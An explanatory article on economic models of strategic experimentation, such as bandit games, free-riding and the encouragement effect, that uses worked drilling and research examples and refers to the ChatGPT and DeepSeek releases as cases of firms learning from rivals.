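# Learning from a rival's AI progress: models of strategic experimentation and the reactions to ChatGPT and DeepSeek

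## What it means to learn from a rival's progress

On 30 November 2022 the American AI company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try for free. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem at length before answering, and let anyone download it. Both releases gave competing developers reason to revise what they had thought possible. Economists study this kind of learning as strategic experimentation, in which several players face the same uncertain option, testing it costs money, and each player can learn from the others' tests as well as its own. The theory predates both companies. Its standard examples are drug trials and oil wells, and the oil well is the easiest to understand.

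### The two-armed bandit

A "one-armed bandit" is a slot machine. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several machines, does not know which pays best, and can find out only by putting money in. Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016), in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, describe the strategic version, in which several gamblers each have a copy of the same machine and can watch what their neighbours win. Most of the economic models have only two options, called arms. The safe arm has a known payoff, such as an established line of business. The risky arm is one whose quality nobody yet knows, such as a research project that may be infeasible. Bergemann and Välimäki, in *Bandit Problems*, describe the choice as between exploration (trying each arm to find the best) and exploitation (playing the arm that already looks best).

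Suppose two firms hold drilling licences on neighbouring sites. The sites share the same geology, so either both have oil or neither does, and both firms put the chance of oil at 50%. Each can afford one well, which costs $24 million. If there is oil, a well has a 60% chance of striking it, and a strike is worth $100 million. Keeping the $24 million is the safe arm, and drilling is the risky arm. Drilling before anyone knows whether there is oil is experimentation. A firm with no neighbour would drill, because its 30% chance of a strike is worth $30 million on average, which is $6 million more than the well costs.

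In real oil exploration, one well's result is only a partial guide to the prospects of another. Hodgson (2024), in *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, fitted a statistical model to the results of North Sea exploration wells from 1964 to 1990. The chance of success at one location had a correlation of 0.47 with the chance at another 18 kilometres away, about the width of one licence block. By that estimate, a firm should revise its view of a site after a result one or two blocks away and ignore results three or more blocks away. Likewise, in research, a rival's result is informative to the extent that the rival's project resembles one's own.

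### Beliefs, and how evidence moves them

A player's belief is the probability it gives to the project being feasible, which for the drillers means the probability that the rock holds oil. The belief before a piece of evidence is the prior and the belief after it is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

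posterior odds = prior odds × (chance of the evidence if the project is feasible ÷ chance of the evidence if it is not)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. A neighbour's well comes up dry 40% of the time over oil and every time over barren rock, so the ratio for a dry well is 0.4. Even odds of 1 then become odds of 0.4, which is a belief of about 29% that there is oil. If the neighbour strikes oil, the belief jumps to 100%, because barren rock cannot produce a strike. A success that can happen only if the project is feasible is called a breakthrough.

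Before the neighbour drills, the other firm faces a 30% chance that its estimate will rise to 100% and a 70% chance that it will fall to 29%. The average of the two, weighted by their chances, is the 50% it started from. A firm can be confident that a rival's test will change its estimate without knowing in which direction.

A rival's failures are worth watching for the same reason. *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation* (Das and Klein, 2020) gives the example of Alzheimer's research, where one company's failed clinical trials influence what its competitors try next. If all the companies keep trying and none succeeds, they all grow steadily more pessimistic.

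Most news about a rival is weaker evidence than oil coming out of the ground. Suppose an impressive demonstration is four times as likely if a new method works as if it doesn't. An observer who began at 50% should move to 80%, and one who began at 10% should move to about 31%. They still disagree, though both reasoned correctly from the same evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), such a disagreement is due to the priors as long as both sides accept the same likelihoods, which they can do if they know, for instance, how often such evidence appears when the hypothesis is true. Scientists often design experiments so that they know this frequency. Companies don't design product launches for that purpose, so outsiders have to guess how good a demonstration a company could have staged with a method that doesn't work. Rivals may well disagree about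 the likelihood ratio too.

### What a release can reveal

Competitors rarely see inside each other's laboratories, so they judge a rival's progress from its releases, papers, prices, benchmark scores and spending. From these they can learn whether a project is feasible, how much it costs, how large the prize is, and how far ahead the rival is. Distinguishing these is useful because each affects a competitor's decision differently.

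Researchers change their beliefs when they learn that something is feasible. *Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (Dosis and Muthoo, 2019) gives the example of superconductivity in ceramic materials. In 1986 Bednorz and Müller announced a ceramic that superconducts at 35 kelvin, a temperature that had seemed impossible, and physicists concluded that other such materials must exist. The next year Wu and colleagues presented materials that superconduct at around 90 kelvin, and hundreds of scientists then joined the search.

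News about cost or the size of the prize changes the minimum belief at which a firm should invest, without changing the belief itself. In the drilling example, a well costs $24 million and a well over oil is worth $60 million on average, so drilling is worthwhile if the firm puts the chance of oil at 40% or more. After a neighbour's dry hole, the other firm's belief is 29% and it should stay out. If it then learns that somebody has found a way to drill for $15 million, the threshold falls to 25% and the firm should drill, even though its belief is still 29%. At the original cost, a strike worth $200 million instead of $100 million would lower the threshold to 20%. DeepSeek's R1 came with low prices and a published account of its training, so it provided information about cost as well as feasibility.

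ChatGPT is a good example of news about the prize. OpenAI (2022) described it at launch as a sibling of an earlier model, InstructGPT, trained by the same methods with slight differences in data collection. A competitor who had followed that work learned rather little about whether such a system could be built, but more about demand for it. According to an account of the launch excerpted by Willison (2023), a software developer and blogger, OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use the tool in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and the tool passed a million users within five days. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, compared it to Netscape Navigator, the browser through which most people discovered the internet in 1994, although web browsers had existed since 1990.

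A rival's lead is hard to judge from a release. The model underneath ChatGPT had finished training in early 2022, so anyone who judged OpenAI's position by the chatbot when it was released was judging work most of a year old.

Feasibility, cost and the size of the prize are facts about the project, and would matter even to a developer with no competitors. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) gives the example of health authorities in different jurisdictions testing the same new drug. No authority loses anything when another cures its patients first, yet each wants to know how the others' trials are going. The lead is a fact about the contest between the players, so these authorities can ignore it. The distinction is not always clear, since a rival's low costs may reflect talent that nobody else can hire, and a large market may be worth much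 less to whoever enters it second.

The basic models are narrower than this list. In the game that Keller and colleagues analyse, the players know from the start what the safe arm pays, how often a good risky arm would succeed and what a success is worth on average. They are uncertain only about feasibility. The superconductors fit this kind of model naturally, but ChatGPT fits only if we stretch "feasible" to mean "worth building" and count its million users as the breakthrough.

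### Two externalities

An externality is an effect of one player's action on others that the player has no reason of its own to take into account. The information externality is the effect of one player's result on another player's belief. In the drilling example, a firm that lets its neighbour go first learns from a well the neighbour paid for, and the neighbour gets nothing in return. The waiting firm has a 30% chance of learning that the oil is there, in which case its own well is worth $36 million after costs. Otherwise it keeps its money. Waiting is therefore worth $10.8 million on average, or about $9.7 million if a year's delay takes off a tenth, compared with $6 million for drilling without the neighbour's result.

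The competition externality is the effect of one player's success on another player's chance of winning the prize. If the two sites sit over a single pool and whoever strikes first drains it, the firm that waited learns for certain that its rock is good but has no oil left to drill for. Lin (2019), in *Do Firms Interact Strategically*, studied drilling on federal lands in the Gulf of Mexico, where neighbours may face both an information externality that helps them and an extraction externality that hurts them. British regulation largely removes the extraction externality. Hodgson explains that when a reservoir crosses blocks with different operators, the rules split the profit among them in proportion, so nobody gains by getting to the oil first. This makes the North Sea an unusually good place to isolate the effects of information.

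In Das and Klein's model, a parameter α sets the strength of the competition externality. The first firm to succeed takes a share α of the prize, between one half and one, and its rival takes the rest. At one half the firms split the prize equally, so neither cares who wins, and at one the winner takes everything.

Dosis and Muthoo call a rival's success a positive information externality and its failure a negative one, because success makes the other firm more optimistic and failure makes it less so. These labels are reasonable for beliefs but misleading for welfare. The dry hole in the example helps the neighbouring firm by stopping it from drilling a well that would lose almost $7 million on average. Klein and Rady (2010), in *Negatively Correlated Bandits*, note that public information cannot make players worse off when information is the only link between them. It can when they also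 compete for payoffs.

One way to separate the two externalities in a real case is to imagine that the same result came from a university that will never sell anything. Any change a firm would still make to its plans is due to information, and the rest of its reaction is due to competition. The information alone can be bad news. Klein and Rady consider two drug companies, one of which thinks a virus causes a disease while the other suspects a bacterium. A success for either is evidence that the other has the wrong hypothesis, and it would be just as discouraging if it came from a university.

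### What counts as an equilibrium

Each driller's best choice depends on what the other will do. Let the licences run for two years, so that a firm can drill in the first year or wait and decide in the second. If both wait, neither has learned anything, and both drill in the second year. A firm's expected gain, in millions of dollars, is then:

| | Neighbour drills in year one | Neighbour waits |
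|---|---|---|
| Drill in year one | 6 | 6 |
| Wait | 9.7 | 5.4 |

An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own plan. It is not an equilibrium for both firms to drill at once, since either would do better by waiting, or for both to wait, since either would do better by drilling. One firm drilling while the other watches is an equilibrium, and it also gives the pair the largest total payoff. But the theory doesn't determine which firm goes first, and each would prefer it to be the other. If they can't settle this, there is another equilibrium in which each firm decides at random, with a probability of only about 14% of drilling in the first year. Roughly three times in four, neither firm drills that year, although either would have started at once if it were alone.

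A lone player does best by experimenting when its belief is above a cut-off and stopping when it is below. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) shows that two players who take turns and see each other's results may not be in equilibrium if they both use this cut-off. The problem arises when the belief is so close to the cut-off that one more failure would end the search, and too low for a test to be worthwhile for its immediate payoff alone. If the first player tests and fails, both stop. But if it skips its turn, the belief doesn't change, so the second player runs the test and the first gets the same information without testing. The first player therefore does better by skipping, so the shared cut-off is not an equilibrium.

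### Where the models came from

The economic literature began with a single player in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974), which models a seller who does not know the demand for a product and must learn it by trying out prices. Even with the best possible policy, the seller can settle permanently on the wrong price, because after a run of bad luck another trial costs more than the seller expects to gain from it. In all the models that followed, players can similarly give up on a project that would have worked.

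In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) gave several players the same bandit problem. When players can learn from each other's results, information becomes a public good, and each is tempted to free-ride by experimenting less and relying on what rivals find. But Bolton and Harris also found an encouragement effect, in which a player may experiment more because good results would lead others to produce further useful information. In their model, good and bad news both arrive continuously, which makes the mathematics hard. Keller and colleagues instead used a model in which a single breakthrough settles the question, and theirs became the standard version.

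Most of this work assumes that every player sees what the others do and how it turns out. Renault and colleagues point out that outcomes are private in some applications. The assumption is strong for AI developers, who see each other's releases but rarely each other's failed training runs.

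## The basic model, in which each player waits for the other's results

In the standard model, which Keller and colleagues published in *Econometrica* in 2005, all the players start with the same belief and see the same evidence, so they always agree on how likely the project is to be feasible. Because the model rules out secrecy and disagreement, the only obstacle to good research is the temptation to let somebody else do it.

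### The set-up

Each player has one unit of effort, such as a research team, and decides at every moment how to divide it between the safe arm and the risky arm. Keller and colleagues describe the game with five quantities:

- N is the number of players.
- s is the yearly income from the safe arm.
- λ (lambda) is the breakthrough rate. If the project is feasible, a player working on it full time has λ breakthroughs a year on average. If it is infeasible, there are none.
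- g is the average yearly income from a feasible project, which is λ times the average value of a breakthrough. It is larger than s.
- r is the discount rate, the amount by which players value income less for each year they have to wait for it.

Suppose two companies, A and B, each have one research team. A team can earn $1 million a year by improving an existing product (s = 1), or it can work on a new project that may be infeasible. If the project is feasible, a full-time team has a breakthrough once every four years on average (λ = 0.25). Each breakthrough is worth $16 million, so a feasible project brings in an average of $4 million a year (g = 4). The companies discount the future at 10% a year (r = 0.1), and both initially believe there is a 50% chance that the project is feasible.

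In the basic model, a feasible project has the same chance of a breakthrough every day, however long the team has been working. A team that has spent three years without one is no closer to success than on its first day, though it has a more accurate belief about whether the project is feasible. This assumption makes the mathematics much easier, but it leaves out partial progress, so feasible and infeasible projects look the same until the first breakthrough.

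### How the belief falls

Let K be the total effort that all players are putting into the risky arm, so K = 2 when both teams work on the project full time. Over a very short time dt, a feasible project produces a breakthrough with probability Kλdt. The chance of no breakthrough is therefore 1 − Kλdt if the project is feasible, and 1 if it is not. If the belief is p and no breakthrough comes, Bayes' rule gives the new belief as

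p + dp = p(1 − Kλdt) ÷ (1 − p + p(1 − Kλdt))

For very small dt this simplifies to

dp = −Kλp(1 − p)dt

The belief falls faster when more teams are working (K) and when a feasible project would succeed sooner (λ). The factor p(1 − p) is largest at a belief of 50% and small near 0% and 100%, where the players are already almost sure. With both teams working, the belief falls at a rate of 12.5 percentage points a year when it is at 50% and 4.5 points a year when it is at 10%.

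The same rule is simpler in terms of odds. Each year of one team's full-time work without a breakthrough multiplies the odds that the project is feasible by e^(−λ), which is 0.78 in the example. *Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021), an experiment in which students played this game for money, expresses the belief as a function of the players' total effort so far, regardless of who made it. After four team-years without a breakthrough, the belief is 27%, whether one team worked for four years or two teams worked for two years each.

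A single breakthrough raises the belief to 100%, so neither company has anything left to learn and both put their teams on the project permanently.

### When to give up

A company that cared only about its present income would work on the project as long as the project paid more on average than the safe arm, which means while gp is greater than s. Its cut-off belief, which economists call the myopic cut-off, is s/g, or 25% in the example. One team working alone would reach that belief after about 4.4 years without a breakthrough.

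A company that thinks ahead should continue for longer, because a breakthrough would tell it to stay with the project for good. The yearly cost of continuing is the income the team gives up, s − gp. The benefit is

λp[g − u − (1 − p)u′] ÷ r

u is the value of the company's position, expressed as a steady yearly income, and u′ is the rate at which that value rises with the belief. The term λp(g − u) is the chance of a breakthrough multiplied by the improvement it would bring. The term with u′ subtracts what the company loses by becoming more pessimistic if no breakthrough comes. Dividing by r converts a permanent gain in yearly income into a lump sum.

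At the moment of giving up, the formula becomes much simpler. The company is about to return to the safe arm, so u equals s, and u′ is zero because a little more pessimism makes no difference to a company that is about to stop anyway. A lone company should therefore stop when

s − gp = λp(g − s) ÷ r

In the example this happens at a belief of about 8.7%. A breakthrough would raise the team's income by $3 million a year, which is worth $30 million at a 10% discount rate. At that belief, staying on the project gives the team a 2.2% chance per year of a breakthrough, so the expected benefit is about $0.65 million a year, equal to what the team gives up by staying.

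If N companies cooperate to maximise their combined income, a breakthrough by any of them benefits all of them, so the right-hand side of this equation is N times as large. Solving for p gives the cut-off belief:

p(N) = μs ÷ ((μ + N)(g − s) + μs), where μ = r ÷ λ

μ (mu) compares impatience with the speed of research. In the example it is 0.4, the 10% discount rate multiplied by the average wait of four years. When μ is very large, because the players are impatient or breakthroughs are slow, the cut-off approaches the myopic one, s/g. When μ is close to zero, the cut-off is also close to zero, and the players almost never give up. The extra income that a feasible project brings is g − s, and the larger it is, the more persistent the players are. The formula gives a cut-off of 0.4/4.6, or 8.7%, for one company and 0.4/7.6, or 5.3%, for two that cooperate.

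A higher safe income s raises the cut-off because research costs more in lost income and success brings a smaller gain. If the existing product earned $2 million a year instead of $1 million, a lone company would give up at 22%. *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric safe options* (Das, Klein and Schmid, 2024) studies two players whose safe incomes differ. When the difference is large enough for both to use simple cut-offs in equilibrium, the player with the higher safe income experiments less. Das, Klein and Schmid offer this as a reason why innovations often come from start-ups rather than established leaders.

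If a project is feasible, the probability that the players abandon it equals the odds of feasibility when they stop divided by the odds when they started. Starting from even odds, a lone company abandons a feasible project with probability 0.087/0.913, or about 9.5%, while two cooperating companies do so with probability 5.6%. The lone company puts in 9.4 team-years before giving up, and the cooperating pair puts in 11.6, which takes 5.8 years with both teams working.

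### Why each company holds back

Now suppose each company cares only about its own income. Neither has a reason to keep researching all the way down to the cooperative cut-off of 5.3%. At a belief just above that cut-off, a little more research is worth its cost to the two companies together, but the company that does it gets only half the benefit and pays the whole cost.

Free-riding starts long before that. Suppose the belief has fallen to 15%. A lone company would keep its team on the project, since 15% is well above 8.7%. But if B's team is working full time, A does better by moving its own team to the safe arm, because it saves $0.4 million a year and still hears of any breakthrough as soon as B has one. If B's team is idle, A is in the position of a lone company and should work, so each company wants to do the opposite of what the other does.

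Keller and colleagues look for equilibria in Markov strategies, where a player's effort depends only on the current belief and not on who did what in the past. In exactly one such equilibrium, all players follow the same rule. When the belief is above an upper threshold, everyone works on the project full time, and when it is below the one-player cut-off, nobody does. In between, each player works part time, at a level that leaves the others indifferent between working and waiting.

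The formula for effort follows from this indifference. A company's position is worth s, plus the benefit it gets from the others' research, plus whatever it gains from its own. An indifferent company gains nothing from its own research, because the benefit of each unit of effort exactly equals its cost, s − gp. Each unit of effort by the others must then be worth s − gp to it as well, at no cost. With N − 1 other players each making effort k, the value W of its position is therefore s + (N − 1)k(s − gp), which gives

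k(p) = (W(p) − s) ÷ ((N − 1)(s − gp))

To find W, Keller and colleagues set the benefit of research equal to its cost at every belief in this middle range, and start from the one-player cut-off, where the position is worth only s. Their solution can be written as

W(p) = s + μs[p/p(1) − 1 − (1 − p) × ln(odds at p ÷ odds at p(1))]

where p(1) is the one-player cut-off and ln is the natural logarithm. At a belief of 15% in the example, W is 1.080 and the cost s − gp is 0.4, so each company puts 0.080/0.4, or 20%, of its effort into the project. The next table gives the effort at other beliefs, and how long the two companies take to get there if neither has a breakthrough.

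| Belief | Share of each team working on the project | Years since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 19.8% | 100% | 2.8 |
| 18% | 55% | 3.1 |
| 15% | 20% | 4.5 |
| 12% | 5% | 9.9 |
| 10% | 0.8% | about 32 |

### How slow the learning becomes

The companies begin to hold back when their belief falls to 19.8%, and after that their research almost stops. Effort falls roughly with the square of the distance between the belief and the one-player cut-off, so halving the distance cuts effort to about a quarter. In a 2003 version of the paper, Keller and colleagues prove that the belief never reaches the cut-off. They compare this to academics writing a joint paper, who each spend less and less time on it after the early enthusiasm has gone but never quite withdraw.

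For the first few years, the two companies together learn faster than a single company would. But a lone company doesn't slow down, so its total research would overtake their combined total after a little under eight years. It would finish its search and return to the safe arm after 9.4 years, when the two companies would still have a belief of about 12% and each be putting around 5% of its effort into the project.

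More players can make this worse. In the middle range, a player is indifferent only when the others' combined effort is at a certain level, which is the same however many players there are. At a belief of 15%, that level is 20% of one team's work, so two companies together do 40% of one team's work, while ten do only 22%. A larger group also starts to hold back sooner, at a belief of 24% for ten companies, though it learns faster than a pair while everyone is still working full time.

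In this equilibrium, the total amount of research doesn't depend on the number of players. Two companies or twenty would do at most 9.4 team-years of work without a breakthrough, as much as one company would do alone. A feasible project still has a 9.5% chance of never succeeding.

This is because a player near the one-player cut-off can't expect help from the others. Hörner and Skrzypacz explain this by supposing that a player expects its rivals to stop at that cut-off. Just above it, the rivals are still working, so the player would rather watch. Just below it, they have stopped, and another failure would only make them more pessimistic, so the player is on its own and does best by stopping too. Only a breakthrough would get the others to work again, and after that their work would teach the player nothing. The model therefore lacks the encouragement effect that Bolton and Harris found.

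The harm from free-riding depends heavily on how promising the project looks at the start. At the starting belief of 50%, a lone company's position is worth a steady income of $2.14 million a year. Cooperation between two companies would raise this to $2.23 million for each, and in the equilibrium with equal effort each gets $2.19 million, about 59% of the possible gain. Free-riding does limited harm here because it begins late. If the project is feasible, there is a 75% chance that one of the companies succeeds before either starts to hold back. If the companies had started from a belief of 15%, they would have held back from the first day, and each would have got only about 7% of the possible gain. By this calculation, promising projects will get most of the research they deserve even when companies can watch each other, but projects that look unlikely to succeed will not.

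### Taking turns

The companies could avoid much of the delay if one worked at full speed while the other watched. In the simplest such arrangement, both would start on the project, A would drop out at some cut-off belief, and B would carry on alone until the belief reached its own cut-off of 8.7%. Keller and colleagues show that this can't be an equilibrium, whatever A's cut-off is.

The 2003 version gives the intuition for why the companies have to swap roles at least once. The total amount of research is the same in any case, so the companies are choosing how fast to do it. B knows it will have to pay for the last stretch by itself, so it is in no hurry to get there. A will get that stretch for free, so A wants it to begin as soon as possible. Just before the last stretch, A is therefore willing to pay for research to bring it closer, and once A is working, B prefers to wait.

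In the example's equilibrium with a single swap, both teams work full time for about 2.8 years, until the belief falls to 20%. Then A works alone for roughly half a year while B watches. At a belief of 18.2% they swap, and B works alone for another 3.4 years, until the belief reaches 8.7% and all research ends. The search takes 6.6 years instead of going on forever, and an average company's position is worth $2.21 million a year, about 80% of the way from the value of working alone to the value of full cooperation.

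A's position is worth $2.24 million and B's just under $2.19 million. A gets slightly more than it would if the two cooperated fully, because B pays for most of the late research, while B gets slightly less than if both had held back equally. Among equilibria with a limited number of swaps, this one is the most unequal and the slowest. If the companies swap more often and share the late work more evenly, each is less tempted to wait, so both keep working full time until their belief falls to a lower level.

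Simple cut-offs become possible when the players differ enough. In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2020) let one player have breakthroughs at a slower rate than the other, as when a small oil company with an inferior drill works next to a multinational. If the gap is large enough, there is an equilibrium in which the weaker player drops out early and the stronger one continues alone, since it has little reason to wait for results from such a slow rival. Whenever this equilibrium exists, it gives the two players a higher combined income than any other equilibrium in which their choices depend only on the belief. If the gap is small, at least one player has to stop and start again, as when the players are equal.

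### Which results depend on the details

Research still ends early when the model allows other kinds of equilibrium and divides time into periods. Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2012), in an earlier paper also called *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, study two players who choose an arm once per period and can use any strategy, including ones that depend on the whole history. When results are public, players in every equilibrium still stop once the belief is below the one-player cut-off, and they never run more than one experiment beyond what a single player would have run. In the version published in 2015, the economists add that having a mediator coordinate the players doesn't help.

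Keller and colleagues found an exception in which players continue almost to the cooperative cut-off. The players take turns, swapping infinitely many times in stints that eventually become shorter than any fixed length of time. No player has a last stint, so each can always expect the other to do a little more. A player who skips a stint is punished automatically, because the belief doesn't fall to the point where the other would take over. In *Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games*, Hörner, Klein and Rady (2019) regard these equilibria as quirks of continuous time, with no equivalent when players move in separate periods.

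The slow pace of research is a much less robust result, because it depends on the assumption that players respond only to the current belief. Hörner and colleagues let players respond to each other's conduct too, so they can threaten to stop if anybody shirks. If they can revise their decisions often enough, the best equilibrium has everyone working full time until the belief reaches the one-player cut-off. Threats can't keep them working past that point in this model. Punishing a shirker requires the others to stop, but after a breakthrough they would all know that the project is worth pursuing and would continue in their own interest.

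With two companies, the different arrangements compare as follows. The last column gives the average value of a company's position at the start.

| Arrangement | Belief at which research stops | Years until it stops without a breakthrough | Value, $ million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company alone | 8.7% | 9.4 | 2.14 |
| Both hold back equally | never quite 8.7% | never | 2.19 |
| Taking turns, with one swap | 8.7% | 6.6 | 2.21 |
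| Full effort, backed by threats | 8.7% | 4.7 | 2.22 |
| Full cooperation | 5.3% | 5.8 | 2.23 |

Free-riding therefore both delays experiments and leads companies to give up on a project earlier than is best for the group. Companies that watch each other closely and can respond quickly may be able to overcome the delay. They would still give up too early, because near the end each company compares the whole cost of another experiment with only its own share of the benefit.

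### A rival's success costs nothing

The model leaves out the competition externality, so a company loses nothing when its rival succeeds. In the example, each company's position is worth about $2.2 million a year at the start. If B has a breakthrough the next day, the value of A's position rises to $4 million a year. A misses the $16 million from that breakthrough, but the next one is as likely to be A's as B's.

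Two companies seeking the same patent are in a different position. If B's breakthrough left A with only the $1 million a year from its existing product, A would gain nothing from B's success and would have no reason to wait for it.

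## What weakens free-riding, and how strong it is in practice

In the basic model, a breakthrough proves that the project is feasible, so a company that has one can learn nothing more from its rivals. Most good research results are less conclusive. For example, a drug that helps patients in a small trial may fail in a larger one, and a high benchmark score may not carry over to real work. When good news leaves some doubt, companies have an extra reason to experiment, because a success would lead their rivals to resume experimenting, and the rivals' results would help resolve that doubt.

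### The encouragement effect

Bolton and Harris described this encouragement effect in 1999. In their model, the risky arm pays an income that fluctuates randomly around a fixed average, and the players don't know whether that average is high or low. As they observe the income, they become slightly more or less optimistic. In the equilibrium where all players follow the same rule, they free-ride on each other, but they also keep experimenting at levels of pessimism that would make a lone player stop.

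*Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits* (Keller and Rady, 2010) found the same effect in a model closer to the basic one. Successes still arrive one at a time, but a poor project can also have them, though less often. If a good project has λ₁ successes per team-year and a poor one has λ₀, each success multiplies the odds that the project is good by λ₁/λ₀. Each team-year without a success multiplies them by e^(−(λ₁ − λ₀)).

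Suppose the two companies from the previous section take on a project of this sort, with the same payoffs and discount rate as before. A good project still has a success every four team-years on average, but a poor one now has one every forty, so it brings in $0.4 million a year instead of nothing. Each success multiplies the odds that the project is good by ten. By Keller and Rady's formula, a lone company would give up when it thought the chance of a good project had fallen to 6.4%. A success at that point would raise that chance to 41%.

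Two companies can't both plan to give up at 6.4%, the belief at which a lone company would. A lone company is indifferent there because the chance of a success is worth exactly as much as the income it gives up. With two companies a success is worth more, because afterwards, at a belief of 41%, both would return to full-time work and each would learn from two teams instead of one. In the example, a success would raise the value of a company's position from $1 million a year to $1.94 million if it is alone, and to $1.97 million if it has a rival, in the equilibrium with equal effort. A company with a rival therefore prefers to continue. Bolton and Harris had shown this only for the equilibrium where everyone follows the same rule, but Keller and Rady prove that in every equilibrium where players respond only to the current belief, somebody continues past the lone player's cut-off.

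The argument holds only if a pioneer's work makes its rivals more likely to return to the project and the pioneer benefits from their return. In the basic model the pioneer does not benefit, because the breakthrough has already settled the question.

The encouragement effect can be very small. With equal effort, the two companies in the example would stop at 6.3% instead of 6.4%, whereas cooperating companies would continue to 4.1%. In a five-player example from Hörner and colleagues, a lone player stops at 45.5%, five players making equal efforts stop at 45.0%, and the group would do best to stop at 27.0%. A larger group strengthens both encouragement and free-riding. As in the basic model, players who make equal efforts never quite reach the stopping point.

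Encouragement helps players more when they take turns. In the basic model, the player who does the last stretch of research alone is worse off near the end than if everybody had held back equally. Keller and Rady show that when successes are inconclusive, all players, including the one who works last, can do better than with equal effort if they swap roles often enough. They also tried rewarding the last experimenter with a better position after a success. In their two-player example, this kept the last experimenter going at lower beliefs, but one of the players dropped out sooner at higher beliefs.

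The effect disappears if players don't discount the future at all. Keller and Rady (2020), in *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, study such players in a setting where everyone also receives a trickle of free outside information. If the trickle is negligible, each player's effort in the symmetric equilibrium is

k = (f − s) ÷ ((N − 1)(s − m))

or full time if this comes to more than 1. Here m is the average income that the risky arm offers at the current belief, and f is the average income of a player who could find out the truth at once. Nothing in the formula depends on what the others will do later, so nobody experiments in order to encourage them. But patience reduces free-riding by itself. At a belief of 10%, the two companies in the example would each put 17% of their effort into the project if they discounted the future at 10% a year, and all of it if they didn't discount.

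### When threats work

In the basic model, players can restore full effort by threatening to stop if anybody shirks, but only until the belief falls to the lone player's cut-off. Hörner and colleagues show that whether threats can sustain effort below that cut-off depends on how much one piece of good news raises the belief.

When the companies' belief is just above the point where cooperating companies would stop, the harshest thing B can do if A shirks is to stop for good. A would not continue alone at this belief, so its shirking would end all research. A therefore weighs the effort it would save against the loss of everything that both teams might find. Cooperating companies make the same comparison, so A keeps working for as long as they would.

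But B may have a success while A is shirking. If this lifts the belief above the lone company's cut-off, both companies will want to work on the project whatever A did, and the threat to stop is no longer credible. Threats can achieve full efficiency only if a success at the cooperative cut-off leaves the belief no higher than the lone company's cut-off. In the example, a success at the cooperative cut-off of 4.1% would raise the belief to 30%, far above the lone company's cut-off of 6.4%. Threats can therefore keep the companies working only until their belief falls to about 6.0%.

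| Arrangement | Research stops at, if a success is proof | Research stops at, if a success multiplies the odds by ten |
|---|---|---|
| One company alone | 8.7% | 6.4% |
| Both hold back equally | never quite 8.7% | never quite 6.3% |
| Full effort, backed by threats | 8.7% | 6.0% |
| Full cooperation | 5.3% | 4.1% |

When news comes only as separate successes, N players can experiment efficiently only if a poor project succeeds more than 1/N times as often as a good one. For two companies, a success must raise the odds that the project is good by less than a factor of two. The condition is easier to meet with more players or more patient ones.

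When news is continuous, as in Bolton and Harris's model, threats can always achieve efficiency if the players revise their decisions often enough. Suppose they review their plans every week instead of every four weeks. The cost a company saves by shirking for one period falls by three quarters, but the typical movement of the belief in one period falls by only half, because random fluctuations grow with the square root of time. A shirker gives up the chance to benefit from an upward movement, and as the periods get shorter this loss outweighs the saving. The movements are also too small for good news to end the shirker's punishment.

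All of these threats require players to see each other's effort. A company that only sees what its rivals release would find it hard to tell shirking from bad luck.

### When silence is good news

News can also come from accidents. In *Breakdowns* (2015), Keller and Rady study players trying out a new technology that may be unreliable. The risky arm occasionally produces large costs, and does so more often if the technology is bad. All the players grow more optimistic as time passes without an accident, and become more pessimistic when any one of them has one.

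Suppose a new production process earns $2 million a year, compared with $1 million for the old one. A sound process never causes accidents, but a faulty one causes an $8 million accident every four years on average, which reduces its average income to zero. Each accident-free year at one company multiplies the odds that the process is sound by 1.28, and a single accident proves that it is faulty.

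A company that starts using the process has no reason to stop before an accident, because until then its belief that the process is sound only rises. If the process is faulty, the company earns nothing on average until the first accident and $1 million a year afterwards. With a 10% discount rate, this is worth as much as a steady $0.71 million a year. A lone company should therefore start if 2p + 0.71(1 − p) is greater than 1, which is true when p, its belief, is above 22%. Two cooperating companies would find a fault sooner, so they should start when p is above 14%.

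Free-riding now means starting late. If A is already running the process, B does better by keeping the old one until the belief reaches 37%. While B waits, either A has an accident, from which B loses nothing, or the process builds up a reassuring record.

This example has an encouragement effect even though one accident settles the question. At a belief of 21%, A wouldn't start on its own. But if A runs the process for about three years without an accident, B will join, and the two companies together will discover any remaining fault sooner. This makes it worthwhile for A to start at any belief above 20%. Both conditions for encouragement hold because an uneventful record makes B more willing to experiment and still leaves A with more to learn.

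The lasting mistakes also differ when breakdowns are conclusive. Players never abandon a sound technology after a run of bad luck, but they may never start using it.

### What students do in the laboratory

Experimenters can set the prior belief and the payoffs, so they can compare behaviour directly with the theory. But people may not follow the theory even when they play alone. Hudja and Woods (2020) found that subjects explored less than predicted in the single-player version of the basic model, and Meyer and Shi (1995) found a strong bias towards choices with immediate payoffs. Low effort in a group is therefore weak evidence of free-riding unless it is compared with the effort of people who have nobody to learn from.

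Hoelzemann and Klein made this comparison with 100 students in Sydney in 2017. The students played in groups of two or three, and each group played six games. At every moment, each student chose between a safe option that gave 10 points a second and a risky one. The risky option had a 50% chance of being good, in which case it gave 2,500 points every 100 seconds on average. Otherwise it gave nothing. Games ended at random, after two minutes on average.

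The students could always see their partners' choices and payoffs. In half of the groups, everyone's risky option had the same quality, so a partner's results were informative. In the other groups, which served as controls, each student's option was good or bad independently of the others'. Free-riding should have appeared in the groups with a shared quality when the belief was between 23% (the cut-off for a lone player) and roughly 35%.

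In this range, students in pairs chose the risky option 51% of the time when they could learn from each other and 78% of the time when they couldn't. The figures for groups of three were almost the same. Eye tracking showed that students in pairs directed 39% of their glances at their partner's payoffs when these were informative, compared with 14% when they weren't.

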